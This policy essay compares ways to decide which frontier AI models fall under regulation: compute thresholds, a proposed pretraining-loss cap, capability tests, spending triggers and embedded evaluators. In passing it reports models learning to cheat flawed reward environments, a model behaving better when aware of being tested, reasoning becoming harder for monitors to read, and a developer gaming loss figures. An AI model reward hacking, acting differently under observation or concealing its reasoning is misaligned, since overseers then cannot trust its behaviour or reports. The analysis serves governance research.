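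The other way is to estimate compute from the number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D), with C = 6ND. Nesov's revised guess for the Claude Opus 4 models is that each token passes through about 450 billion parameters and that Anthropic used about 60 training tokens per active parameter, or 27 trillion in all. That gives 6 × 4.5 × 10¹¹ × 2.7 × 10¹³, or about 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below the Californian threshold of 10²⁶. But this covers only pretraining, and the total would have gone over if reinforcement learning had added more than 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

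SB 53 counts the compute used for reinforcement learning, fine-tuning and other major changes after the original training run. The AI Act also counts the compute a developer uses to make synthetic training data. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model and another 4 × 10²⁵ to have an older model write some of the training text. Its total under the AI Act is 1.2 × 10²⁶, but it could argue that its total under SB 53 is 8 × 10²⁵ and that the California law doesn't apply.

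Neither law counts the compute used for experiments before the run or for training the older model. The version of New York's bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have partly addressed this by covering any model distilled from a frontier model, if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute.

### The case for a compute threshold

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that training compute is the best available measure for deciding which models deserve a closer look. Benchmarks can only be run on a model that already exists, but a developer that has to reserve 29,000 chips for three months knows before training starts roughly how much compute it will use. A regulator can therefore impose duties early enough to matter.

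Compute is also easy to check. An outsider can estimate it from the number of chips, the length of the run and the power bill, without seeing the model's code. A compute limit also leaves small developers alone. At the price per FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4's training, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $100 million. That fits with Anthropic's statement to Willison (2025) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train and would not count as a 10²⁶ model.

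Heim and Koessler accept that compute is an imperfect guide to risk. They want regulators to use it only as a first filter that triggers notification and testing, and to base any further requirements for the developer on the test results.

If a compute threshold catches a harmless model, the developer wastes some money on tests. Missing a dangerous model is worse, because then nobody has to test it. The threshold should therefore err on the low side, and the debate over setting it at 10²⁶ operations is mostly about the models it misses.

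### The case against

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that thresholds as governments had written them were likely to fail. Smaller models keep overtaking larger ones. Fine-tuning, tools and written-out reasoning can make a model much stronger with very little extra training compute, and the compute used to answer questions doesn't count towards the total. Hooker also objected that governments hadn't justified their numbers. When the US chose 10²⁶ operations in 2023, no public model had reached it, so the government was in effect predicting that something would change at that scale, and nobody knows how to predict which abilities will appear when.

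Since she wrote, the industry has moved in the direction she described. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* pointed out in early 2025 that lawmakers in several countries were relying on the assumption that bigger pretraining runs were the way to better AI, just as companies were turning to reasoning at the time of use. GPT-5 later beat GPT-4.5 with less training compute.

As remedies, Hooker proposed thresholds that adjust automatically, for instance by covering some top percentage of each year's models, and an index that combines compute with other signs of risk.

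### How better algorithms move models under the line

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the training compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of six each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two. At the older estimate of a factor of three each year, it would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ in one year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two.

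California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, a little over 14 months before Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026. If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls sixfold a year, a model that needed 10²⁶ FLOP at the signing would need only 1.2 × 10²⁵ by the disclosure. If it falls threefold a year, the model would need 2.7 × 10²⁵. To cover the same abilities as when it became law, SB 53 would by then need a threshold close to the European one.

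Developers also keep training bigger models, so a fixed threshold catches more of them over time. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025, was the first model to use more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Extrapolating the trend, Epoch expected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10²⁶. Both forecasts came before Anthropic disclosed that it had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP for most of its 2026 models, so they may be too high.

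A fixed threshold may keep catching the most capable model, as long as its developer also uses the most compute, while missing more and more models that can do what the best model could do a year earlier. How much the missed models matter depends on the danger. People worried about AI systems that nobody can control care mostly about the newest models, while people worried about help with a biological weapon care about every model that can give it.

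A threshold that rises with the largest training runs, as Hooker suggested, keeps the number of regulated models manageable. Kumar and Manning calculated that a law covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far would catch about 14 to 16 models a year. But such a threshold is bad at catching models with dangerous abilities that are no longer new. If the threshold rises fivefold a year with the largest run, while the compute needed for a particular ability falls sixfold, the ratio between the two grows by a factor of 30 every year.

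### Anthropic's request for 10²⁵

Anthropic supported SB 53 and called its threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP a starting point. Since June 2026 it has asked for a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. According to IT之家, McCandlish renewed the request in December, when he disclosed how little compute most of the year's Claude models had used and warned that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone can miss strong models. Kaplan went further, writing that a developer might in future stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, even if it did not limit the speed of its research, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report in the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

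That last claim is a forecast, and the evidence for 2026 is less dramatic. If Nesov is right about Mythos and Fable, the threshold still catches the top of Anthropic's range but misses models that would have been the best in the world perhaps a year earlier.

McCandlish also said that relying on the 10²⁶ threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, outside regulation. The Batch's *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack* describes an accidental cyberattack on the company that came from OpenAI. It is hard to confirm that the threshold was the reason, because companies usually keep their models' training compute secret. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers death, injury or a raised risk of catastrophe, so a break-in that hurt nobody might have fallen outside the law even if the model had exceeded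 the threshold. The incident is therefore weak evidence for lowering the threshold, though it may be good evidence for widening the definition.

The change Anthropic requests would also burden Anthropic. If the company trains more efficiently than its competitors, as it believes, more of its models than theirs lie between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, and the change would bring those models under the law.

A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would still need revising. Cutting it tenfold offsets about 15 months of progress if algorithms improve sixfold a year, or about 25 months if they improve threefold. Each further cut also covers cheaper training runs. At Grok 4's cost per FLOP, a 10²⁵ run costs about $10 million and a 10²⁴ run about $1 million, which is within reach of many start-ups and some universities. Restricting the duties to large developers avoids burdening these smaller ones, but it also means that once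 a small developer can afford to train a dangerous model, the law won't cover it.

### A limit on pretraining loss

In November 2026, Pachocki proposed a limit based on pretraining loss instead of compute. Developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they had reached a concrete milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written-out reasoning. Further limits would follow. Unlike any of the compute laws, this would be a cap, though a voluntary one.

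Loss has a large advantage over FLOP as the basis for a limit. It falls when a better algorithm or cleaner text makes pretraining more efficient, so the limit doesn't have to be revised every year. Pachocki adds in OpenAI's essay that this is true no matter how much of the research AI systems do. Loss also doesn't saturate as benchmark scores do, and it gives a warning before reinforcement learning begins.

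The limit would soon matter. According to 机器之心, GPT-6.2 Astra is at 0.761 and OpenAI's best unreleased model in November was at 0.732. Another step of the same size would take OpenAI to about 0.70, where Pachocki expects new abilities to appear.

At present, though, nobody could write the number into an agreement. Anthropic measures its loss on different text and reports 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, which scores about the same as GPT-6.2 Astra on the AECI (179.4 against 176.4, though Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal set-up). On Anthropic's scale, even the first Claude, from March 2023, had a loss of 0.313, so a rule against going below 0.70 would have banned it. Developers would need to share a test text and a unit, and Microsoft's test on OpenAI's code suggests that the main obstacle is whether they are willing to.

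Kaplan welcomed the data but raised three objections to the limit. One is that loss doesn't reflect the gains from reinforcement learning, so a limit between 0.88 and 0.90 on OpenAI's scale would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Pachocki lists the same weakness and proposes limits based on loss "and other measurements", so the two companies disagree less on this than the headlines suggested.

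Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could make its loss look worse with almost no harm to its product. It could change how quickly the adjustments to the parameters shrink at the end of pretraining, train partly on some other goal, or let the format of the test text drift away from that of the training text. Outside testers would help only with the mismatched format, because the other two changes really do make the pretrained model worse at predicting text. Reinforcement learning would then produce an equally good product, and customers wouldn't complain because they don't pay for low loss. To look weak on a broad capability index, a developer would have to sell a worse model or lie about its scores, and an auditor would be more likely to catch a lie.

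The third objection is about safety. If developers can't improve pretraining, they will take smaller pretrained models and put them through much heavier reinforcement learning, perhaps with some ordinary next-token training hidden inside it. Kaplan thinks this is the more dangerous road. Anthropic runs thousands of practice environments, and a mistake in how one of them awards points can teach a model to chase the score by cheating. In Anthropic's automated audits, its larger pretrained models came out better behaved (lower is better):

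| Model | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

Four models from one company are weak evidence, and Kaplan calls it preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most aware that it was being tested, and such awareness may make a model behave better during the test.

OpenAI, by contrast, worries that as loss falls, models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan concedes this, and also that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when asked to. He replies that the models used to watch for misbehaviour will improve with pretraining too. Neither company has published anything that would settle which effect is larger.

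METR estimates that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025, without a matching acceleration in capability scores, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Researchers disagree about why. If the relation between loss and capability changes this much between periods, a compute limit based on last year's relation could be far too strict or far too loose.

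*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) cites another point from Anthropic's reply, that companies could spend the waiting time looking for better ways to train. They would then be ready to make a large jump on the day the limit moved. Still, the METR staff member who posts as Tenobrus, quoted by Mowshowitz, called loss "directionally much better than just compute" because it reflects gains in efficiency.

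### Testing what a model can do

The obvious alternative is to regulate models by their abilities. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much of a company's AI research is done by AI. The proposals for federal law in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) include compulsory tests by government agencies or licensed organisations. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the tests would concentrate on biology, cyberattacks, loss of control and national security, and that the regulator could ban the release of a model that was too dangerous.

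Tests come closest to measuring what people are worried about, and they can still catch capable models when better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train them. But by the time a model is tested, it already exists and could be stolen. A general index like the AECI is also a poor guide to a specific danger, since a model might score well on mathematics and know little virology, especially if its developer filtered that material out of the training text.

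When a model is tested matters as much as what the test measures. In November 2026 Anthropic's best public model scored 179.4 on the AECI and its best internal one 186.3. A rule that applied only at release, with a threshold of 180, would have caught none of Anthropic's released models and missed the two strongest models it was using. Amodei's proposals would require a risk assessment before training and another before internal use. Common Dreams reports that they also include a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successor.

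Mowshowitz, in his commentary on the essay, agrees with most of this but doubts that it would bind anyone. He can't see how to specify a risk report that a reluctant company couldn't easily game. He also points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 and keeps a separate one, its Responsible Scaling Policy. The big companies already test their models before release, so requiring tests would change little unless somebody can act on a bad result.

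### Developer size and spending

A law can also base its criteria on the company instead of the model. SB 53 does this in part with its revenue test, and the 2025 version of New York's bill defined a large developer partly by whether it had spent more than $100 million on compute to train frontier models.

A trigger based on total research spending still works as algorithms improve, because companies that find cheaper ways to train spend the savings on more research. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models for less than about $100 million each, but by You's figures it has spent several times that on compute and infrastructure every year since 2023. A trigger set at $100 million a year would have covered it the whole time. Research spending also includes the experiments, unreleased models and teacher models that a FLOP count leaves out, and accountants already audit it.

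A spending threshold can miss developers of capable models. Based on the figures in their stock-market filings, a threshold of $100 million would cover the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax, but one of $500 million would cover neither, although American developers take both companies' models seriously. Outsiders know these figures only because the companies went public. A spending rule would also miss a small group that spends thousands of dollars fine-tuning an open-weight model into something dangerous. Such a rule is much better suited to risks from huge research programmes, such as AI systems speeding up their own development, than to the spread of a particular ability.

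### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit "embedded evaluators", independent experts with roughly the access of an employee. They could examine unreleased models and see whether a company had counted its compute honestly or made its loss look worse than necessary. METR's assessment of Anthropic was separate from that promise, but it shows why access is useful. Outsiders had no other way to learn how much the company had sped up or to rule out training compute as the reason.

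Anthropic decided what the public could read of METR's evidence. ETV Bharat reported that METR takes no payment from AI companies but depends on them for access and for free use of their models. Mowshowitz thinks the promise of employee-like access has already shrunk in practice, because even a well-meaning company has trade secrets to protect.

Evaluators can't replace a threshold, because a law still has to specify which companies must give them access. But evaluators could make nearly any threshold work better.

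### What data would show which trigger works

A trigger can fail by missing models that turn out to be dangerous or by catching many that don't. To compare triggers, researchers would need the same facts about every strong model since about 2023, including unreleased ones: training compute counted by one method, loss on the same text in the same unit, capability after training, results of outside tests for dangerous abilities, and the developer's research spending that year. They could then apply each trigger to these models and count its mistakes.

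Only a tiny version of this comparison is possible with public figures. It covers four models released between December 2024 and April 2025. The compute columns are based on outside estimates, except that Anthropic itself said Claude 3.7 Sonnet was below 10²⁶.

| Model | AECI score | Above 10²⁶ FLOP? | Above 10²⁵ FLOP? | Stopped by a loss limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 137 | Probably | Yes | Yes |
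| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 140.5 | No | Probably | Unknown, because Anthropic uses different text |
| o1 | 142.5 | Probably not | Probably | No |
| o3 | 149 | Probably not | Probably | No |

Both the 10²⁶ threshold and the loss limit single out the weakest of the four models. The 10²⁵ threshold catches all four, but it would also have caught GPT-4 in 2023, so it doesn't separate them from a much weaker model. It works as a first filter but would be useless as a cap. A score of 140 separates the models neatly, but only because the table ranks them by capability. It matters more whether high scorers also do well on tests of dangerous skills, and four models are too few to show that.

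Companies could give the missing data to a regulator in confidence. Anthropic accepted a competitive disadvantage when it disclosed a single upper bound on its compute, and McCandlish said the issue had become too important for secrecy. Disclosing exact figures for every model would be a greater disadvantage, so embedded evaluators are the most likely people to collect them. Data on models just below a threshold would be the most useful. If outside testers regularly examined a sample of models between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP and found dangerous abilities as often as they did above 10²⁶, the 10²⁶ threshold would be in the wrong place. If they found almost none, Anthropic's models would be an exception, and a revenue test might be enough to cover them.
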